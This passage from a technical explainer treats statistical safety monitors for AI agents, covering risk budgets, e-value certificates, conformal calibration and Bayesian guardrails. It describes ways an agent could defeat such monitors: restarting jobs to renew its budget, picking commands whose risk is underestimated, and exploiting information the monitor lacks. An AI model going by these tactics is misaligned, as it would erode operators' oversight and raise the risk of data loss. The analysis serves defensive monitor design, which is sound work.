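| 1,000 | 53% |

With no limit on the number of tests, a false positive is certain. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives the usual name for this, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

The practice was common in medicine. Of 40 investigators in a survey that Pocock describes, 33 had analysed their results while the trial was still running, and most had no rule for when to stop. Pocock's remedy is a stricter threshold at each look, 1.58% if there are five looks or 1.06% if there are ten. Four years earlier, Klim McPherson had published nearly the same figure for ten looks, 1.07%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

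Pocock applied the threshold for five looks, 1.58%, to a lymphoma trial. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. That difference is significant at the 5% level but not at 1.58%, so Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. The stricter threshold works only if researchers decide in advance how many times they will look.

Teams that build AI systems rarely know that number. Lindon, of Netflix, warns that AI agents running their own experiments recreate the old problem because they check data as it arrives and launch follow-up studies on borderline results.

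### A certificate for any number of looks

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, describe a certificate for a team that watches a reliability dashboard and ships when the numbers look good. It works like a bet against the hypothesis that the system is unreliable. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to refute, is that the next mission's chance of success, given all earlier outcomes, is never above some level p₀. The bettor starts with 1 and after each mission multiplies the holding by

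$$1 + \lambda\,(y - p_0),$$

where y is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The betting fraction λ may depend on earlier missions but not on the one about to run. If the null hypothesis is true, this factor averages at most 1, so the holding is a supermartingale. It is also an e-process, meaning a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. The team issues the certificate when the holding reaches 20, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever issuing a false one is at most 5%.

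With p₀ = 80% and λ = 0.625, a success multiplies the evidence by 1.125 and a failure halves it. A system that never fails earns the certificate after 26 missions. A system with a true success rate of 90% needs a little over 80 missions on average.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the certificate on 8,000 simulated systems with a success rate of exactly 80%, each running up to 500 missions. For the six values of λ they tried, at most 4.71% of the systems ever got a certificate. The average time to certification ranged from 14.6 missions with the largest bet to 403.9 with the smallest, which they treat as the delay caused by a badly chosen bet. But every certificate in this simulation was false, so these averages don't measure how long a good system has to wait. A system with a 90% success rate would need more than 250 missions with the smallest bet. With the largest, a single failure wipes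 out 99% of the evidence, and the system has only a 23% chance of succeeding in all of its first 14 missions and getting the certificate at that point.

Rare failures require more testing. To certify that less than 5% of server jobs lose data, the company needs at least 59 test jobs without a loss. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. A conventional test needs just as many clean runs, so the large number is mostly due to the rarity of the failures. Checking the results early can even reduce the amount of data needed. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with about the same error rates. A test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses, while one that can stop at any time needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased.

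The null hypothesis is stricter than it may appear. Suppose a vendor supplies either a version that always works or one that never does, with equal probability. Before anyone has tried it, every mission has a 50% chance of success. With p₀ = 50% and λ = 1, eight successes multiply the evidence by 25.6, so the company issues a certificate half the time instead of 5% of the time. The certificate is right about the version the company received, but not as a claim about the vendor's versions in general.

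The test does not assume that failures are independent, which is useful because agents often fail together. When one copy of a model handed 6,000 missions to another copy, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed.

A certificate can also stay in force after the system becomes unreliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues put a certified system through 340 failures in a row, and it kept its certificate, as they intended. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20, so a later collapse doesn't make the certificate invalid. But the certificate is evidence only that the success rate was above 80% at some point, so a company that wants to know whether its agent still works has to start a new test. Bhardwaj and colleagues also treat a model upgrade as ending the guarantee.

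### Deciding when to release an answer

A coding agent that writes a program, tests it and revises it has to decide when to hand it over. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) treats this as a problem of repeated looks. If a wrong program has at least a 5% chance of passing the test at each attempt, regardless of earlier results, then the chance that a wrong program passes within ten attempts is at least 40%.

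The method collects wrong programs that scored well on the visible tests. It ranks each new program's score against this pool, converts the rank into evidence, and multiplies the evidence over successive attempts. With a 10% limit, it releases a program when the product reaches 10. If the pool is hard enough, the chance of a release on a task that the agent can't solve is at most 10%.

This was tried with a small open model that made ten attempts at each Python task. The method used the results of 30 tests, and 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. The table separates the 30 tasks on which no attempt was correct from the 148 on which at least one was.

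| Release rule | Released on unsolved tasks | Released on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions are confident | 77% | 78% |
| The visible score is high and stable | 23% | 93% |
| One score passes the 10% level | 0% | 0% |
| Accumulated evidence reaches 10 | 0% | 77% |

The rule based on one score never released anything because 24 of the 170 wrong programs in the pool had perfect visible scores, so the rule put the chance of a wrong program scoring perfectly at 14.6%, too high to allow a release. Accumulating evidence made releases possible, but took 6.3 attempts on average, compared with 2.0 for the confidence rule. Zero wrong releases in 30 tasks is encouraging but weak evidence, since a rule with a true error rate of 5% would achieve it 21% of the time.

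One example reveals a weakness. On a pattern-matching task, the agent wrote a wrong program ten times and got the same visible score of 0.967 each time. The evidence grew by a factor of about 1.185 with each attempt and reached 5.5. Cho and Sun present this as a success because the agent ran out of attempts before the evidence reached 10. At that rate, the evidence would have passed 10 at the fourteenth attempt, and the agent would have released a wrong program. The guarantee requires each score to be no more impressive than the pool given everything that came before. An agent that repeats the same mistake probably violates this condition, because a repeat of the same score is hardly new evidence.

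Cho and Sun prove a limit on how much small violations can raise the risk. If each step's distribution is off by at most ε, and one step can multiply the evidence by at most M, the chance of a wrong release within T steps is at most α(1 + Mε)ᵀ. With α = 10%, ε = 2% and M = 5, this bound is 26% after ten steps and exceeds 100% after 25.

### Starting again with a fresh budget

A 5% bound on one run does not limit how many runs there will be. If the company gives each new job on the same database another 5%, the supermartingale from the charging proof jumps by 5 percentage points at every restart. This happens whether the previous job finished, ran out of budget or ended because the agent declared it complete. If an agent uses its whole budget on one command, then ends the job and opens another for the next command, it in effect gets its budget back for having survived.

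Evidence can carry over from one test to the next without this problem. Ramdas and Wang prove that a researcher may stop a test at any stopping time, design a new one after seeing the results, and multiply the new test's evidence by the old test's final value. If the old test ended at 0.4, the new test's evidence has to grow fiftyfold for the product to reach 20. A team that instead discards each poor result and restarts at 1 adds another 5% chance of a false certificate each time.

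A risk budget can carry over in the same way, so that each job starts with what the previous one left. The company can also divide the budget among future jobs in advance. If the first job gets half of the 5%, the next a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds 5% however many jobs there are. But the shares shrink quickly, and the fourteenth job gets only 0.0003%. If job k instead gets 5%/(k(k + 1)), the total still stays within 5%, and the fourteenth job gets 0.024%.

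Alternatively, the company can openly accept a risk that grows with time, as Huang and colleagues do by adding to the budget at every step. They call this kind of limit an interval risk bound, and a designer can state it per task, per million steps or as a combination. In one simulation with articulated trucks, they set the limit at one in a million per task, which they say equals about one expected collision per year of operation, similar to the rate for human drivers in trailer yards.

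The company might likewise accept a 5% chance of data loss per year, which allows up to a 40% chance over ten years. Each new period should start on a fixed date, because an agent that can choose when a period ends can renew its own budget.

### Running without an end

Suppose an agent runs on a server indefinitely, executing 1,000 commands a day, each with a 0.001% risk of losing data. Under the charging rule, a 5% budget lasts five days. If the agent kept running after that, the chance of a loss would reach about 50% by day 70.

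*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives a general version of this argument for agents that overlook safety constraints during long tasks. If the chance of failure at opportunity k is at least hₖ after every safe history, then

$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ opportunities}) \le \prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-h_k) \le e^{-(h_1+\dots+h_n)}.$$

If the sum of the minimum risks hₖ grows without limit, the chance of avoiding failure forever is zero. A bound below 100% on failure over unlimited operation therefore requires the sum to be finite, so the hₖ must shrink towards zero. Under the charging rule, for example, a monitor with a 5% budget can allow at most 50 commands with a charge of 0.1% or more, and at most 5,000 with a charge of 0.001% or more. Once it reaches either limit, every later command must have less than the corresponding charge.

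An even split like the one in *CENTRY* fails altogether without an end date, because an infinite run would leave nothing for each step.

These limits apply only to commands that could cause a failure. An agent can read logs forever if doing so carries no risk. It can also keep working if the system becomes safer, for example because the company adds a second, independent backup. Otherwise the company has to settle for a limit on the risk in each period.

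### When the person who stops knows more than the monitor

The optional stopping theorem covers stopping rules that use only the history on which the monitor's risk figures are based. But an administrator may know things that are not in that history.

Suppose a disk rebuild is under way 10% of the time, and switching to the fallback during a rebuild loses data in 5% of cases. At other times the switch is safe. The monitor can't detect rebuilds, so it estimates the fallback's risk at 0.5% and reserves that much. But rebuilds slow the server, and the administrator halts the job only when the server is slow. If the server is slow only during rebuilds, the fallback's actual risk is 5%. With the other 4.5% of the budget already used on commands, the total chance of failure is about 9.3%.

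Stopping the agent based on information the monitor lacks can also make leftover budget unsafe to carry over. Suppose 5% of database moves are hard and always fail, and the rest are easy and never do. The monitor can't tell them apart, so it deducts 5% from the risk budget for any move. An administrator who can tell them apart stops the agent before the easy ones and does them by hand. The agent still loses data in only 5% of jobs, because stopping it can't cause extra losses. But in the other 95%, it still has the 5% it would have used on the move. If it uses that on another risky command, the total chance of failure rises to 9.75%, the same as if the monitor had returned the 5% after a successful move.

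Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, study the same problem for statistical evidence. They simulated series of independent random zeros and ones and tested each for randomness with an e-process, a running measure of evidence, computed from only a summary of the data. The e-process was valid if the decision to stop also depended only on that summary, but they stopped each test at the first run of five zeros in the raw data. Over 10,000 simulations, the average evidence against randomness was 1.39, when it should have been at most 1.

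A limit on a probability still holds when the person deciding when to stop has extra information, but a limit on an average may not. If the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, that limit covers every moment, including one chosen by a better-informed person. A certificate issued at 20 therefore keeps its 5% error limit. But a team can't safely treat the value at a stop chosen with extra information as ordinary evidence and combine it with other tests.

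Choe and Ramdas fix this by discounting the evidence. One valid discount replaces the highest value reached so far, e, with √e − 1. Evidence of 20 then counts as about 3.5, and evidence must reach 441 to count as 20. Other discounts lose much less when the evidence is very strong. Choe and Ramdas also prove that, in general, some discount of this kind is necessary.

For the server job, giving the monitor the administrator's information before it sets its charges is simpler. If that isn't possible, the company should reserve enough budget for the fallback's worst moment and cancel any leftover budget when someone stops a job for reasons the monitor can't see.

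## What happens to the bound when the risk estimates are wrong?

If the monitor subtracts less than a command's true risk from the risk budget, the total chance of failure can exceed the original budget. The excess depends on the size of the errors and on which commands the agent picks. An agent that chooses among many commands tends to pick those whose risk the monitor underestimates, so the total can far exceed the budget even when the estimates are right on average.

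### Three bounds on the damage

Let r be the true risk of a command, c its charge, and u the undercharge, which is r − c if the charge is too low and 0 otherwise. Recall that M is the remaining budget plus 1 if the run has failed. In the charging proof, M could never rise on average. With an undercharge, it can rise by at most u:

$$E[M_{t+1} \mid H_t] = B_t - c_{t+1} + r_{t+1} \le M_t + u_{t+1}.$$

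Adding this up over the run gives

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \delta + E[u_1 + u_2 + \dots],$$

where the sum covers only the commands that the agent actually runs. If the server agent runs 50 commands and the monitor undercharges each by 0.1 percentage points, the bound rises from 5% to 10%. The calculation also works with the plain difference r − c in place of u. The bound is then tighter, because overcharges on some commands offset undercharges on others.

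Errors are often easier to state as a ratio. Suppose the true risk is never more than κ times the charge. The quantity to watch is then κB + F, where F is 1 after a failure. A command lowers κB by κc and raises F by r on average, and r is at most κc, so the total never rises on average. It starts at κδ, which gives

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \kappa\delta.$$

A company that trusts its risk estimates to within a factor of two can keep the total chance of failure at or below 5% by giving the monitor a budget of 2.5%. But no κ is large enough to correct an estimate of zero for a risky command. If the monitor estimates zero risk for commands with a true risk of 0.01%, the agent can run 1,000 of them without using any budget, and the chance of failure is 9.5%. Deducting a minimum amount from the budget for every command prevents this, because it limits how many commands the agent can run.

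Statistical estimates usually come with a confidence level instead of a guaranteed ratio. Suppose the probability that every charge in the run is high enough is at least 1 − η. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \delta + \eta.$$

To prove this, we freeze M just before the first undercharged command runs. The monitor can't tell when that is, but the proof only requires that the history determines it. Up to that moment every charge covers the true risk, so the frozen M is a supermartingale, and the chance of a failure before the first undercharge is at most δ. Any other failure requires an undercharge, which happens with probability at most η. A company that wants to keep the total chance of failure to 5% can therefore give the monitor a budget of 3% and reserve 2% for the chance that some charge is too low.

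The 2% chance of error has to cover all the estimates together. Suppose the company tests one type of command repeatedly, sees no failures, and wants to count it as a 0.1% risk with at most a 2% chance of being wrong. It needs about 3,900 clean tests. With ten types of command, each estimate can have only a 0.2% chance of being wrong, which takes about 6,200 clean tests per type. That is only about 60% more tests per type, so the number needed depends mostly on how rare the failures are. The tests also have to resemble the conditions in which the agent will run the command.

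### How choosing the lowest estimate breaks the bound

Suppose the agent can choose among ten commands to do the next part of the job, each with a true risk of 1%. For each command independently, the monitor estimates the risk as 0.2% one time in ten and about 1.09% otherwise. The average estimate is 0.1 × 0.2% + 0.9 × 1.09% ≈ 1%, so the estimator is unbiased.

To save budget, the agent takes the command with the lowest reading. At least one of the ten readings is 0.2% with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The average charge is therefore

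$$0.65 \times 0.2\% + 0.35 \times 1.09\% \approx 0.51\%,$$

about half the true risk. If the agent gets ten new readings at every step, a 5% budget pays for nearly ten commands on average, and the chance of failure is about 9%. With more candidates it is higher still. If there are so many that one of them always reads 0.2%, the budget pays for 25 commands and the chance of failure is 22%. That is close to the 25% limit from the ratio bound, since the true risk here is at most five times the charge.

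*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a controller that uses a similar rule. It picks the most valuable action among those with an acceptable predicted risk. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. People who rank options by estimated value and pick the best should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The winner's curse is a related effect in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01. It also cites auctions in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit.

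Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the decision-maker already knew about such options. In the worked example, if all commands of this kind were known to carry a 1% risk, the monitor would count 1% against its budget for each command, whatever the estimate. The correction depends on that prior knowledge being right.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in simulated robots. A model proposed several short movements, and a second simulator predicted what each would do. This second simulator had deliberate errors, such as noise of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects. In one analysis, the selection rule discarded every movement that looked unsafe and took the most useful of the rest. With five candidates, it chose an unsafe movement 95 times. With 75 candidates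 at the same decision points, it did so 161 times. Part of the increase may instead have occurred because the rule made no choice when every candidate looked unsafe, which is more likely with only five.

Across all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect simulator, the share fell to 4.5%, so the simulator's errors removed most of the possible improvement. Choosing among the candidates at random, with better-scoring ones more likely to be picked, cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2% for one type of error and from 7.8% to 5.2% for another. Reweighting the safety and progress scores helped in some cases and made others worse.

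Designers can cause the same problem when they choose a monitor's settings. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) studied safety monitors that pass some cases to a stronger model. Each monitor had to reach a target accuracy of 78% or 80%, and could miss it in at most 10% of trials. When the researchers accepted any threshold that met the target on the calibration data, the monitors missed it on new data in 41% to 47% of trials. When the threshold also had to pass a statistical test, they missed it in 4% to 6%, though in one setting the test approved a threshold in only 18% of trials. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) suggests splitting the data and using one part to choose the setting and the other to estimate its risk.

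### An agent that knows more than the monitor

The estimator in the last example is unbiased but not calibrated, since 1% of the commands with an estimated risk of 0.2% fail. But even perfectly calibrated estimates aren't enough for the bound to hold if the agent has information the monitor lacks.

Suppose the monitor rates a large group of commands at 1%. Half of them are harmless and half carry a risk of 2%, so 1% of the group fail, as predicted. Only the agent can tell the two halves apart, perhaps because it has read a log file that the monitor never sees. If the agent always chooses the dangerous ones, a 5% budget allows five commands at a true risk of 2% each, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

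Even a non-malicious agent that favors speed will prefer the dangerous commands if they are faster because they skip a check. The estimates will still look perfect if the company validates the monitor on all the commands the agent could have run.

For the guarantee to hold for every agent, each charge must therefore cover the risk given both the history and the fact that this agent chose this command. Here the choice is evidence of danger, so a monitor that knew how the agent chooses would charge 2%.

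Giving the monitor everything the agent can read would help. In simulations by Choe and Ramdas, a test based on the raw data remained valid where one based on a summary of the data did not. The raw-data test's average evidence was 0.25, below the permitted maximum of 1. But even if the agent and the monitor read the same log file, the agent may draw conclusions that the monitor misses.

### When a guarantee holds only on average over the calibration data

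Errors can also come from the data used to set up the monitor. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) study a question-answering service that looks up documents and returns a set of possible answers. A miss is a set that omits the right answer. The service uses conformal prediction, which scores how poorly each possible answer fits and sets a cutoff using questions with known answers. For a target miss rate of 10% and 100 such questions, the cutoff is the 91st lowest score among the right answers.

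This keeps the miss rate at or below 10% on average over all the calibration samples the company could draw. But the company draws only one sample and uses its cutoff for thousands of questions. When the scores have no ties, the average miss rate is 9.9%, but about 45% of samples give a cutoff with a miss rate above 10%.

Wrong risk estimates invalidate the limit on false alarms for a monitor that gathers evidence by betting, as the reliability certificate does. The evidence starts at 1, and each question multiplies it by 1 + λ(y − b), where y is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, b is the permitted miss rate and λ is the size of the bet. The limit holds only if the chance of a miss, given the history, never exceeds b.

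To see what goes wrong, suppose half of all calibration samples lead to a miss rate of 7% and half to 13%. The average is 10%, as promised. With b = 10% and λ = 1, each question multiplies the evidence by 0.97 on average in the first case and by 1.03 in the second. After 100 questions, the average evidence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.97^{100} + 1.03^{100}\right) \approx 9.6,$$

although it should be at most 1. The error stays the same for the whole deployment, so it compounds instead of averaging out.

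A risk budget adds risks instead of multiplying evidence, so errors of this kind can cancel across calibration samples if nobody's choices depend on them. But an adaptive agent may well react to them. If it learns from earlier runs which commands' risks the monitor underestimates, it can choose those commands more often.

Dubey and Huo repair the guarantee with a method called Anytime-FC-RAG. The operator chooses a version of the service before drawing new calibration questions for it. The operator then uses these questions to calculate an allowance, an upper limit on the miss rate that has only a small chance of being too low for the sample actually drawn. With 100 questions and a 1.25% chance that the limit is too low, the allowance is 17.5%. The monitor uses this allowance in place of the 10% target, and must fix its bet and all its other settings before each question arrives.

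Every new version needs a new allowance, and each allowance could be wrong. If the operator gives each of 100 allowances a 5% chance of error, at least one is wrong with probability 99.4% when the errors are independent. Dubey and Huo therefore set a total calibration budget for the life of the service. Attempt number k may use a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of this budget. The shares sum to 1, so the operator can make any number of attempts. With a budget of 2.5%, the first attempt can have a 1.5% chance of error, the second 0.38% and the tenth 0.015%. Attempts that the operator discards also count, because otherwise the operator could keep drawing samples until one gave a convenient result.

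The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most the error allowed for the betting test plus the calibration budget. The proof sets the evidence to zero as soon as an allowance in use is wrong, similar to how the earlier proof froze M before the first undercharge.

It is tempting to take a shortcut and consider only the runs in which every estimate is right. Dubey and Huo construct an example in which that argument fails, and the server job can show why. Suppose the first command has a true risk of 3% and the monitor charges 3%. If it destroys the data, the job ends. If it succeeds, the monitor makes another estimate, which is wrong 2% of the time. Failed jobs never reach the second estimate, so they are overrepresented among the jobs without a wrong estimate. The chance of failure in those jobs is at least

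$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.98} \approx 3.06\%,$$

which is above the 3% budget. The excess is small, and the total is still within 3% + 2%, but a proof can't rely on the 3% limit holding in that subset.

In simulations with 100 version changes, the method raised an alarm or used a wrong allowance in 4.9% of runs, below the 10% limit. When each allowance had a 5% chance of error, this happened in 99.2% of runs. In a separate test with a 5% limit, a monitor that set its allowance after seeing the outcome raised false alarms 15% of the time.

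Dubey and Huo also replayed scores from a small open language model, Qwen2.5, on a set of exam questions. With a total error limit of 5%, the monitor raised an alarm in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. These runs drew on the same pools of questions, so they are weaker evidence than 432 independent deployments would be.

When a smaller model replaced the original, a cutoff from new data kept the miss rate at 9.9% on average, but with a cutoff based on the old model's scores, it rose to 16.4%. Calibrating each new version separately still assumes that the version's scores follow the same distribution in use as in calibration.

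### Calibrating on the commands the agent chooses

One way to correct for selection is to check the estimates only against commands the agent chose. In the example with ten candidates, the company would find that 1% of the chosen commands rated at 0.2% fail, and would raise the charge to 1%. With the better-informed agent, it would find that 2% of the chosen commands rated at 1% fail.

For a fixed agent and a fixed monitor, the total chance of failure is at most the risk budget δ plus the expected sum of r − c over the commands the agent runs, where r is a command's true risk and c is the risk the monitor charges for it. If the charges are right on average over those commands, the expected sum is zero and the bound δ holds in principle, even if some individual charges are too low.

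Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, apply the idea to a controller that adjusts a language model's settings during training and is meant to make progress without making the training unstable. They divided recorded runs into groups, built a provisional controller from all the groups but one, and replayed it on the group left out. They then corrected the risk estimates using only the actions it chose and whether the run later became unstable.

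The table compares three versions of the risk model. The error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, in percentage points.

| Risk model | Error, all actions | Error, chosen actions | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 4.8 | 5.8 | 12.9% |
| Calibrated on all actions | 2.7 | 3.9 | 10.1% |
| Calibrated on chosen actions | 2.6 | 2.2 | 8.3% |

The two calibrated models have almost the same error when tested on all actions. They differ noticeably only on the chosen actions, so a company that checks only the overall error would miss the difference. The comparison rests on three training runs per method. An average error of 2.2 percentage points per decision would still be far too large for a 5% budget that has to cover many commands.

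This remedy assumes that the deployed agent makes choices the same way as the agent that produced the calibration data. Hu and colleagues found that risk estimates learned from one controller became less accurate as the deployed controller's choices diverged from that controller's. The error on chosen actions rose from 4.1 to 10.8 percentage points. It rose less, from 3.6 to 5.3 points, when the risk model accounted for the deployed controller's later choices. When they moved the system to a larger model without refitting it, the share of failed runs rose from 12.6% to 20.4%.

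Changing the charges can change which commands the agent chooses. If the company raises the charge for one kind of command, the agent may switch to another kind whose risk the monitor underestimates. The company then has to collect new data and calibrate again, possibly several times.

Another option is to require calibration within many overlapping groups of commands, which statisticians call multicalibration. For the server job, the groups might include commands run after a failed test, commands that skip a confirmation prompt and commands run while the disk is nearly full. If the agent prefers dangerous commands because the disk is nearly full, the monitor's estimates will still be right for that group. This also assumes that the groups capture whatever the agent's choices depend on. The company can't define a group using information it never records, and even 20 yes-or-no features give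 over a million combinations, most of which would have too little data to reveal a rare failure.

### Conformal methods for shifts caused by the agent

Ordinary conformal methods assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phones, uses this assumption to limit the average rate of harmful actions. An agent that changes its behaviour after calibration can violate the assumption.

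*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with data from an agent that the company already considers safe and corrects for how a new agent would behave differently. Suppose 2% of the safe agent's commands are forced deletions, and 10% of the new agent's would be. Each forced deletion in the old data then counts five times in the estimate of the new agent's risk.

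The method limits how much more likely an action can be than under the safe agent. With a limit of 2, a forced deletion could be at most about twice as likely. The method starts with a very low limit, at which the agent behaves like the safe one, and raises it step by step. It stops before the estimated risk exceeds the company's tolerance, and the estimate always includes one untested action with the worst possible outcome. The search starts from the safe end because an aggressive setting can look safe by chance, and choosing the most aggressive setting that looks safe would favour such errors.

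In one test, a model proposed sequences resembling those in protein design. Without the method, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the design constraints, but using it kept that rate under control. The settings that also improved the designs allowed more than 60% of proposals to be invalid, so this test provides little evidence about budgets of a few percent.

The method requires knowing the probability of each action under both agents, which a company may not have if it uses a language model through an outside provider. It also assumes that the tasks don't change. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), which supplies part of the theory, allows the agent to change which inputs it selects but assumes that the same visible input always has the same distribution of outcomes. The better-informed agent violates this assumption. The correction would not change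 if this agent ran commands rated at 1% exactly as often as the safe agent did but chose the dangerous ones.

Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average risk over calibration samples, with a small extra term for how sensitive the chosen limit is to any single observation. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim for a guarantee that holds with high probability for the sample actually drawn. They estimate the largest amount by which the method is likely to underestimate the risk of any candidate, and add it to every candidate's estimate. In the example with ten commands, the largest underestimate is 0.8 percentage points. Adding this to every reading raises the 0.2% reading to 1%, so the charge is high enough whichever command the agent picks. The drawback is that the commands that read 1.09% are charged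 at 1.89%.

The method assumes a finite list of candidates and a fallback with acceptable risk. Its guarantee is also asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit, and it applies to each round of learning separately. A company that splits its 5% into 3% for commands and 2% for wrong charges needs the 2% to cover all rounds together. Split evenly over 20 rounds, that allows each round only a 0.1% chance of error, and an asymptotic guarantee doesn't specify how much data that would take.

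## Can the monitor stay safe by assuming the worst plausible model?

The monitor can stay safe this way if the true model is among those it still considers plausible. It charges each command against the budget at the highest risk that any plausible model gives it. These charges cover the true risk of every available command at once, so the agent can't exceed the budget by searching for commands whose risk the monitor underestimates. However, this caution also makes the monitor block many safe commands.

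### How far the weight of the true theory can fall

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a monitor that keeps a list of theories about the world. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible next observation, given the history. The monitor starts with a prior weight for each theory, and the weights sum to 1. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that theory assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again.

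The evidence can be misleading, so the true theory may lose weight. Suppose a server's new disk is faulty, but the monitor starts with equal weights on the disk being sound and being faulty. A faulty disk passes a check 60% of the time and a sound one 90% of the time. The weight of the true theory falls from 50% to 40% after a pass and rises to 80% after a fail. The inverse of that weight starts at 2 and becomes 2.5 after a pass or 1.25 after a fail, so its average after the check is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 2, the same as before.

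The same holds in general. Let wᵢ be the weight of theory i and pᵢ(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and let a star mark the true theory. After the observation, the inverse weight of the true theory is

$$\frac{1}{w_*^{\text{new}}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(z)}{w_*\,p_*(z)}.$$

To average this over the possible observations, we multiply by p\*(z), the actual probability of each, which cancels the same term below the line:

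$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{w_*^{\text{new}}}\right] = \frac{1}{w_*}\sum_i w_i \sum_{z:\,p_*(z)>0} p_i(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_*}.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities in each theory sum to at most 1, and so do the weights. The inverse of the true theory's weight is therefore a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this weight ever falls below η times the theory's prior is at most η. With a prior of 20% and η = 2%, the weight stays at or above 0.4% with probability at least 98%, however long the job lasts.

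The observations don't need to be independent, because every probability is conditional on the history, including the agent's earlier choices. Bengio and colleagues also show that the limit can't be improved in general. Suppose the true theory has a small prior weight and gives a particular first observation a probability of 2%, while a rival gives it 100%, and the two agree on everything afterwards. In the 2% of runs where the monitor makes that observation, the true theory's weight falls by nearly 98% and never recovers.

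### The worst theory that is still credible

To get a limit on risk, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight. The monitor keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below η times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − η the true theory never leaves the credible set. The true risk of any command is then at most the highest risk that any theory in the set gives it:

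$$r_{\text{true}} \le \max_{i \text{ credible}} r_i \quad\text{for every command, at every step.}$$

Suppose the monitor has five theories about the new disk when the agent proposes to move the database.

| Condition of the disk | Weight | Risk of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 0.1% |
| Slightly worn | 30% | 0.5% |
| Badly worn | 6% | 2% |
| Faulty controller | 3% | 10% |
| About to fail | 1% | 60% |

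The weighted average of the theories' risks is 1.23%. With α = 0.1, only the first two theories are credible, so the monitor counts 0.5% against the budget, which is less than the average. That amount rises to 2% with α = 0.05, 10% with α = 0.02, and 60% with α = 0.005. If every theory started with a weight of 20% and the company wants η = 2%, α has to be below 0.004, so the monitor must count 60% and refuse the move.

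More evidence can change this. If a disk that is about to fail passes a read check 60% of the time and other disks almost always pass, two more clean checks reduce the last theory's weight to about 0.36%. With α just below 0.004, the monitor can then drop that theory and charge 10%.

In practice, the company may not know a lower limit for the true theory's prior weight. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, avoid the problem by keeping every theory whose weight is still more than η times its own prior. The same supermartingale guarantees that the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − η. A bad prior makes the set larger, but the guarantee still holds. The method also works when the theories form a continuous family, such as every possible failure rate between 0 and 1.

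Bengio and colleagues give two alternatives that are less useful for a monitor. One takes the largest product of a theory's weight and risk, and divides it by η times the true theory's prior. In the table, this gives 0.6%/0.004 = 150%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. The other assumes independent observations. After enough of them, the theory with the largest product of weight and risk never understates the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how many are enough.

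### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its paying features, and individual rewards vary around that average. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous, just as a business's most profitable choices may be its least safe. The hidden list is one of 1,024 possibilities, all equally likely at first. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

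They compared four guardrails, each of which blocks an arm if its estimated risk of explosion exceeds a threshold C:

- one uses the highest risk in the credible set;
- one uses the theory with the largest product of weight and risk, although the observations are not independent;
- one uses the average risk over all theories;
- one cheats by using the true risk.

With α close to 0, the credible-set guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like the guardrail that uses the average. The guardrail that wrongly assumes independence was about as cautious as the credible-set guardrail with a low α.

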